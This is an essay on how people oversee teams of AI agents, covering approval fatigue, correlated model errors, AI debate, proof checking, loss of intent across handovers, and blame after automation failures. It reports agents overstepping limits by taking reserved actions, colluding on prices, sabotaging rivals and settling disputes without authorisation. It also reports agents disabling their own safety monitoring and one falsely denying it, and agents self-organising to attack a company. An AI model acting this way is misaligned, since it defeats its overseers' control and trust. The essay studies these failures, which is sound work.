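The main reason for caution about these experiments is that the assistant was wrong about half the time. A good model is wrong far less often, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. A director can even find it hard to improve on deferring. Suppose a group of agents is right 95% of the time, and a director correctly judges 70% of both good and bad proposals. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are bad, and she objects to 35 of them. She also objects to 285 of the 950 good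 ones, so only about one in nine of her objections is correct. If the agents improve to 99% and she does not, only about one in 43 is correct.

Whether she should still object depends on what happens when she objects and how much harm a bad proposal could do. For routine letters, stopping 35 bad proposals is not worth losing 285 good ones. Objecting is worthwhile if it only leads to a five-minute check and a bad proposal could delete a database.

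Looking things up does not necessarily make a director a better judge either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people check a GPT-4 model's long answers by searching online. The participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

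### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents give a more realistic picture, because many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a very careful user might approve just as many. The figure for plans suggests that users push back when asked about something they have a view on. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will build, while a permission request may show one line of code whose effect is hard to work out.

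Testing for rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without examining them enough to have rejected a bad one, requires planting a bad proposal. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

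Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to let each action through. It blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had missed, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer protecting her company's database would probably look harder. But evidence from real use is consistent with them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched the requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

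Users can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, that share passes 40% by the time users have completed 750 sessions, and they interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%.

These users seem to be moving from approving each step to monitoring the work, much like Sheridan's supervisor. That could be an improvement, because people can click approve without checking the work but have to notice something to interrupt it. However, the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have behaved differently from the start.

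### When the models agree

A director who can't judge the work may ask several models to judge it and count their votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five models vote on whether each of 65,295 Linux software packages, far more than a person could examine, involves cryptography. If each of five models is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, and all five are wrong only about once in 3,000 cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

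Real models fall in between, and a formula from survey statistics estimates where. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. The correlation is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. A hundred such models would be worth 1.98, and no number of them could be worth more than 2, because the limit is 1/*r*.

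The formula comes from how averaging affects variance, a measure of random scatter. Averaging *n* independent error rates divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which cancels much of the benefit. The formula therefore measures how much independent information the votes contain, but does not by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

Several teams have measured the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies.

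| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions. Those unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for all majority votes. If the models had erred independently, the unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent models would be.

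A director would most like to rely on the three leading models in the last row. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not help much. On the same test, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models, so a director who consults another company's model gets a less independent second opinion than it appears.

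Older models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nobody has established why, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests common misconceptions, faults in the questions and biases from shared training data.

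Voting can also hide a correct answer that one of the models has found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of fifteen models. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A director who saw the dissenting answers would know which questions to check, but she would need to know enough law to tell which answer was right.

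Asking one model repeatedly gives her even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings by the same model are worth between one and two independent ratings. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's worth rose from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table.

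She can check a sample with little effort. Hirsch and colleagues examined 390 of their packages by hand. If a director checks a random sample of that size and finds that 90% of the votes were right, the true figure is probably within about three percentage points of that. She can also find errors that all the models share, which she couldn't do by counting their votes, but she has to be able to judge each package in the sample correctly.

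### Judging a debate

Models can argue instead of voting, and a person who knows less than they do can decide between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two models take opposite sides and make short statements in turn, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

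*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge might have to read. Suppose one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. The other, Bob, says her answer is wrong and points to a step he says is faulty. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result Alice claimed for it and the two inputs it depends on, and checks only that step. There must be at least one faulty step for Bob to point to if Alice's answer is wrong, and there is none if it is right. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps.

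Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe how debate could help a judge. Without debate, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. With debate, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It includes working out who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly.

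This result also assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step, and the judge never makes a mistake in checking it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption of unlimited computing power, and proves that for some problems the debater with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. But real models may produce an argument whose flaw neither model can find. The question must also break down into steps with definite answers, which is possible for "Does this calculation follow?" but not for "Is this bus network fair to the suburbs?"

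Experiments with human judges have given moderately encouraging results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Over 448 debate sessions, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued for a false one. A director who hears only from a lead model is in a similar position whenever that model is wrong.

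Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate looks large partly because about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject, which put initial accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy after debate was less than eight points above that level. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, gave 65.3%.

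These two experiments had different results on whether a model could replace the human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some weaker models and made others less accurate. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges with human-like profiles (78.5%) than from people (70.1%).

Both also compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, which is easy to improve on. In a study of 192 people, Recchia and colleagues used a more accurate adviser, a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The reason may be the same as for the director who objected to 285 good proposals. If she is right 70% of the time after hearing a debate, she should not overrule agents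 that are right 95% of the time on that basis alone, but she could use the debate to decide which proposals need a closer look.

Judging the work may also get harder as models grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods in four games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

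### Work that a computer can check

A director can judge some work without being able to follow it. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step, so a person can accept millions of lines without reading them, as people did with the Fermat and Riemann proofs. The checker is as accurate after fifty approvals as it was at the start, and persuasion can't get a bad step past it. It also shares no training data with the models that wrote the proof, so it doesn't have their blind spots.

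But the person still has to know what the proof establishes. Suppose the director of the refund agents wants proof that their software never pays back more than the customer spent. An agent writes this in Lean as "price − refund ≥ 0", with both amounts as whole numbers of pence, and proves it. Lean's ordinary type for whole numbers has no negatives, and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement is therefore true of every refund, including one of £500 on a £5 kettle. The proof is valid, so the checker accepts it, but the director needed a proof of "refund ≤ price".

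The checker has made her task much smaller, since she can examine a one-line statement instead of a million-line proof. But to notice this mistake she would have to know how Lean subtracts. She would also have to read the definitions behind the statement, since a wrong definition of "refund" would be just as damaging.

Most software has tests but no proof of correctness. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Even so, they can let one person accept a very large amount of code. Suppose one engineer supervises agents that translate a 500,000-line program from an older language into Rust in ten days. The engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, just to get through the original in that time.

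Nobody reads code carefully at that speed, so the case for accepting the translation has to rest largely on automatic checks. Tests that check only what the finished program does can be run on both the old and new versions. They might cover its main functions, how it works with other software, and bugs that users have reported. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a program the computer can run, also rejects many programs that could misuse memory, except in passages the programmer has marked as unsafe.

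A translation could pass all of these tests and still cause trouble for users who depend on untested behavior of the old version, such as the exact wording of an error message that their software searches for. The tests also don't show whether engineers will understand the new code well enough to repair it.

A translation is an unusually favourable case for a low-volume director, because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. If she doubts a result, she can run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs. When agents build something new, she has no old version to consult, so somebody has to decide what the tests should require. If the agents write the tests as well, she has to judge those too.

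## Whether the models carry out what the director meant

The director of the refund agents might write, "Clear the backlog by Friday, but ask me before paying anyone more than £200." She can settle hundreds of claims with that one sentence, as long as the agents act on what she meant.

Her sentence doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each claim or to each customer, which matters for a customer with three claims of £150, who would get £450 in total. The lead model has to choose one reading, and may not tell her that there was another. It then rewrites her sentence for its helpers, perhaps as "Settle these 40 claims by Friday", which omits the limit. If the three claims go to three helpers, none of them can see the total. The lead then condenses the helpers' notes into a report, and she reads that the team settled every claim in line with her policy.

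A helper that sees only its own part of the job may also take that part too far. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "goal drift", in which a subtask or role replaces the overall goal. For example, a helper that verifies claims might ask every customer for two more receipts. Each request would be reasonable in itself, but together they would delay the work past its Friday deadline.

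### Five handovers

A handover is any point at which one model passes a task or a result to another. If each handover preserves the director's intent with probability 0.95, and the losses are independent, the intent survives five handovers with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same calculation with a 3% loss at each handover, and finds a total loss of 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. Both rates are assumed for illustration.

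Checking and repetition can change the result a good deal. Suppose a check finds and repairs 80% of the losses visible to it.

| What the system does | Chance that the intent survives five handovers |
|---|---|
| No checks | 77% |
| Runs the whole chain three times and takes the majority result | 87% |
| Checks each message against the one before it | 95% |
| Checks the final result against the director's own words | 95% |
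| Checks every message against the director's own words | 99% |

If a check compares each message only with the previous one and misses a loss, it can't catch that loss later, because every later message agrees with the faulty one. A check against the director's own words can still catch it at each later step. The single check at the end does about as well as the step-by-step comparison, but it happens after the refunds have gone out.

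The table assumes that checks fail independently. If all of them miss the same losses, the last row falls to 95%. Repetition has the same weakness, and the figure stays at 77% if all three runs misread "anyone" in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that at least one link in the chain check against an independent source. But if the three runs interpret the instruction differently, the director can find out before anyone gets paid that it was unclear.

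The calculation also treats every handover as equally risky and every part of an instruction as equally fragile. Experiments suggest that neither is true.

### Losing the limits but not the goal

For *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks that combine work the user wants done with actions the user reserves for later approval. In one task, the agents must validate and prepare payments to suppliers but not issue any until the user agrees, although the tools for issuing them are available throughout. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it, so the only pressure to act without approval comes from the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

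In hierarchies, supervisors pass work down to helpers, and their rewriting preserved the goal much better than the limits. Hierarchies completed all the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for networks of equals. But they also took a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for networks of equals and 0.4% for a single agent.

Hierarchies with one level of supervisors took reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks, while those with three levels did so in 19.8%. More than seven in ten losses of a limit happened at the first handover, when the lead restated the task. The extra levels therefore did not lose more limits, but they seem to have created more opportunities to act on a loss that had already occurred. Xu and colleagues can't be sure that depth itself is responsible, since the deeper systems also had more handovers and more contact with the tools.

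This complicates the case for a lead model. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a lead that checked its helpers' outputs kept errors from multiplying. A lead that is good at catching wrong answers can apparently still be bad at passing on prohibitions.

Whether helpers respect a director's limit also depends on which models they are. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a team of its own copies, the helpers often did not receive the limit, but in hierarchies they took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When the helpers were the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the figure was 24.9%. The copies of Sol had mostly held back without being told to, which hid the lead's omission. A director who pairs Sol with cheaper helpers to save money would not learn of this risk from a test of the lead alone.

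Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a separate component compared every action with the user's original request before it went ahead. This reduced reserved actions in every combination of models and lowered the share of work completed by 1.6 percentage points. In the other, each agent passed a written policy to the next and could tighten it but not loosen it. This stopped every reserved action, but the agents tightened the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required. These results favour checking actions against the director's own words. However, whenever a check called for the user's confirmation, the software approved the action automatically, so the experiment doesn't show what a real user would have done.

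Agents can also exceed a shared limit even when each stays within its own. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which five service agents could compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own limit, and a cap applied to their combined payments, which exceeded it in 47 of 60 runs. In another simulation, an agent acting for someone without full access asked a specialist agent for information, and restricted details reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the person was entitled to see but never did.

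### What reaches the customer, and the director

Ma and colleagues also followed a piece of information as it passed through a company. A finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. Agents turned the meeting into a summary, a customer database entry, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. The researchers ran this process 150 times, using ten models.

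In 137 of 146 cases, the first summary misstated how firm the manager's support was, but it misstated the approval itself in only 3. One step later, 43 of 150 database entries misstated the decision. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misled the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. A series of small mistakes can mislead the customer in this way. For example, "inclined to support" becomes "supports", a status field lists the request as reviewed, and the agent that writes the email takes "reviewed" to mean "approved".

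Later steps in a chain can also catch errors. They stopped false information about the discount's status from reaching the customer in 60 of the 96 cases in which it appeared during a handover. Ma and colleagues then had AI agents diagnose the failures and redesign the workflows, and reran each workflow 20 times with a single model. The compensation stayed under the cap every time, and the false claim about the discount reached the customer in 3 runs. The models and tasks were the same, so the improvement came from the redesign.

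Models can also fail to carry out what a director meant when she changes her mind. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that instructions a user had withdrawn continued to affect the result. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated material. On a separate test, keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. A director who revises her agenda every week, as Baum and colleagues advise, therefore needs a way to ensure that last week's version no longer affects the result.

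### Anthropic's groups of Claude agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several agents, warns that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. It lists six ways such groups fail, including lost messages, cascading errors and conformity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments that measure several of these failures.

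In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, which told the agents to form their own teams, specified the teams, or appointed one agent as chief executive. The choice made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human could follow.

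The models differed in how they worked together. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. But better coordination did not produce a better game, and Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in this area and need a good deal of human direction. Rearranging the team achieved almost nothing, so a director would have had to supply judgement about games.

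Groups did better when the agents did not depend on one another. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, with a shared forum and a separate agent to judge the findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code found 21. However, the group used about four times as much text and made roughly half its finds outside those sections. Within the assigned sections, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of work.

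Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. That is harmless, but when agents had to share a computing system with limited capacity and could not coordinate, each sent requests very frequently to try to get its jobs in. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Copies of one model may likewise all misread a director's instruction in the same way.

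A group of agents can choose wrongly even when its members have the necessary facts between them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but facts that only one agent had showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, especially as the teams grew. This lowered their performance but made them harder for a hostile member to mislead.

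### Collusion and conflict

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

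A shop owner who asked for as much profit as possible would have got close to that, but she would also have become party to a price-fixing agreement, which is illegal in most countries. Like nearly everyone, she presumably meant "within the law", but the agents did not apply that limit because she had not stated it.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible jobs. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

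A truce between agents can still go against what their director intended. In many truces, the agents cleaned up after themselves and asked for a human to intervene, as most directors would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version, and the losers abandoned the programming language their instructions specified. The agent working in Rust also looked for measures of speed that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Nobody had authorised the agents to settle the dispute themselves.

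### A few sentences that made a difference

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

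Appointing a lead helped here, especially one told to rank the jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the single agent. In the game experiment, a chief executive had made no difference, perhaps because the researchers asked it only to hand out assignments and did not tell it what a good game would be like.

In another simulation, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, then rebook the routine patients they displaced. Sometimes the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then added instructions not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on what other callers report about a patient, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose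 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

This is some of the best evidence that a director who writes very little can still control the models. The agents followed a few sentences of instruction through thousands of calls, and those sentences changed the outcome for about a quarter of the patients. But the researchers wrote them after studying how the teams had failed, and a director who hasn't seen the failures would have to guess what to write.

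### The agents' own reports

A director will often ask the agents about such failures. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared what agents said about responsibility with how they behaved. They paired 800 agents, all running on the model Llama 3.3 70B, in a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offered more food but a greater risk from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the outcome. Each player then divided the credit or blame between the two of them.

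People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, and the agents did the same to a lesser extent. People whose choices gave more weight to their partner's outcome tended to show less of this bias, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Among the agents it was weaker still (−0.15), and it nearly disappeared (−0.04) once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore almost useless for judging how far it would accommodate its partner. Okada and colleagues warn that anyone who oversees a group through such reports alone could misjudge how the group will behave.

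The study covers one fairly old model in one game. Assigning blame also requires judgement, and an agent that does it badly might still report accurately which files it changed. The result is mainly evidence against asking agents who was at fault and using their answers to predict what they will do next.

Agents' factual reports can also be false. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed a monitor. In the other case, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), a helper agent had planned to keep the necessary alerts. The lead agent, which restates the task near the top of the chain, then widened the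 user's instruction by deciding that it covered those alerts as well.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet for the behavior and has not established whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring. A director would need to know which, because clearer instructions should help with overzealous agents but would do little about agents that evade monitoring.

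A director can make reports easier to check by requiring evidence from the record. Ma and colleagues used a model to audit 100 runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure, and it found all 44. When the auditor had to cite specific steps for each finding, the citations led to real steps in 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote its findings as free text. A citation to a real step may still fail to support the claim, but the director knows where to look.

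### Agents that organise themselves

An agent may also act on what other agents tell it instead of what the director instructed. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a security test had organised themselves unprompted, through a channel nobody had set up for that purpose, and attacked another company. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

The research strategist Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the group probably made its members' misbehaviour worse. He also points out that agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may mainly have encouraged what they were inclined to do. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead was an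 important reason these agents deferred to others. That still matters to any director, because an agent that has learned to take orders from other agents may take them from the wrong one.

### When nobody wrote the limit down

Agents often stay within their instructions. The 1,000-agent Fermat run lasted more than a day and proved exactly the theorem its directors had specified. Even the hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested left the reserved actions alone in 88.3% of tasks. Agents follow instructions most reliably when something outside the chain keeps the instruction from changing, as the proof checker did for Fermat and the comparison with the original request did for office work.

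No such device can enforce a limit that the director never stated. She then depends on what the models learned in training, and on whether it carries over to her situation. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training does carry over. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

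Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw one kind of training fail to generalize. But they mean a director cannot assume that a model will respect her unstated limits because it behaves well in its developer's tests.

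Working in a group may weaken those limits further. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared simulated consultancies and software firms, staffed by agents, with single agents given the same tasks. In the organisations, one agent made a proposal and specialists improved it, each from the standpoint of its own role. On average, the organisations met the business goals better but scored lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but their work was also less harmful when they did not refuse. In one task, the organisations' solutions attracted more views than a single agent's but recommended a higher proportion of articles containing misinformation. A director who had asked only for more views would have got them, but she might well have rejected the solution.

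## What goes wrong when human authority is overstated

Suppose a media company adopted a plan like that one, and a reporter asked why its site was promoting misinformation. The company could truthfully reply that a human had approved the plan. Most readers would assume someone had looked at the articles and found them acceptable, although the director may have seen only a forecast of views. She might lose her job without anyone asking who had set up the agents to pursue only views.

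### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can similarly protect an automated system's reputation. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer no longer prevented manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after the stall warning sounded, when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Once the nose was high enough,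 the computer treated its own reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose then brought the warning back.

The pilots had enough time and height to recover, so they could have prevented the crash. But other people had made a recovery much less likely. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, and Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and was beginning to replace them. The official French report described a combination of causes, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

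In May 2026, 17 years after the Paris-Rio crash, a criminal court for the first time held anyone other than the pilots responsible. The Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both plan to appeal to France's highest court, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). "Solely" may overstate the companies' responsibility, given what the pilots did.

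Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Misplaced blame tends to fall on operators soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

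Someone who approves the work of AI agents can end up in the pilots' position even without an emergency. The Straits Times mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. Suppose a senior engineer has forty such changes to approve before lunch, and one of them takes down a website. The record will include her signature but probably not the name of whoever gave her forty changes to approve.

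### A check that makes a system acceptable

Overstating human authority can also do harm before anything has gone wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and argues that promising human oversight lets governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or refuse.

Suppose an agency will accept a benefits system only if it wrongly cuts off at most 1% of claimants, and the system on offer wrongly cuts off 5%. The agency adds a human reviewer and assumes she will catch 90% of the errors, which would lower the rate to 0.5%. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the rate is 4.3%. She still prevents some harm, but the agency would have rejected the system if it had not counted on her.

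To avoid this, many policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer is free to overrule the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that these conditions improve decisions, or that people can reliably weigh all the relevant information. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training.

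Green's best example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but let courts use it in sentencing as long as judges exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that changes nothing, and if it does change sentences, the worries about error and bias still apply.

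Judges also make mistakes without COMPAS, so a flawed score, imperfectly checked by a judge, might still be an improvement. Green cites evidence that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than officials. But this defense of COMPAS should rest on measured results for the judge and the score together, because the judge's presence alone doesn't support it. Green's evidence also comes mostly from people who review one prediction at a time, so it applies more to a director who approves the agents' proposals one by one than to one who writes and revises a normative agenda.

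### Who escapes scrutiny

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief later did the same on national television, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but this did not make the system more accurate.

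The same thing happened after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish reports that investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own safety features whenever the system was driving. Someone at Uber had made that choice well before the safety driver looked down into her lap. With those features on, the Volvo would probably have stopped in time.

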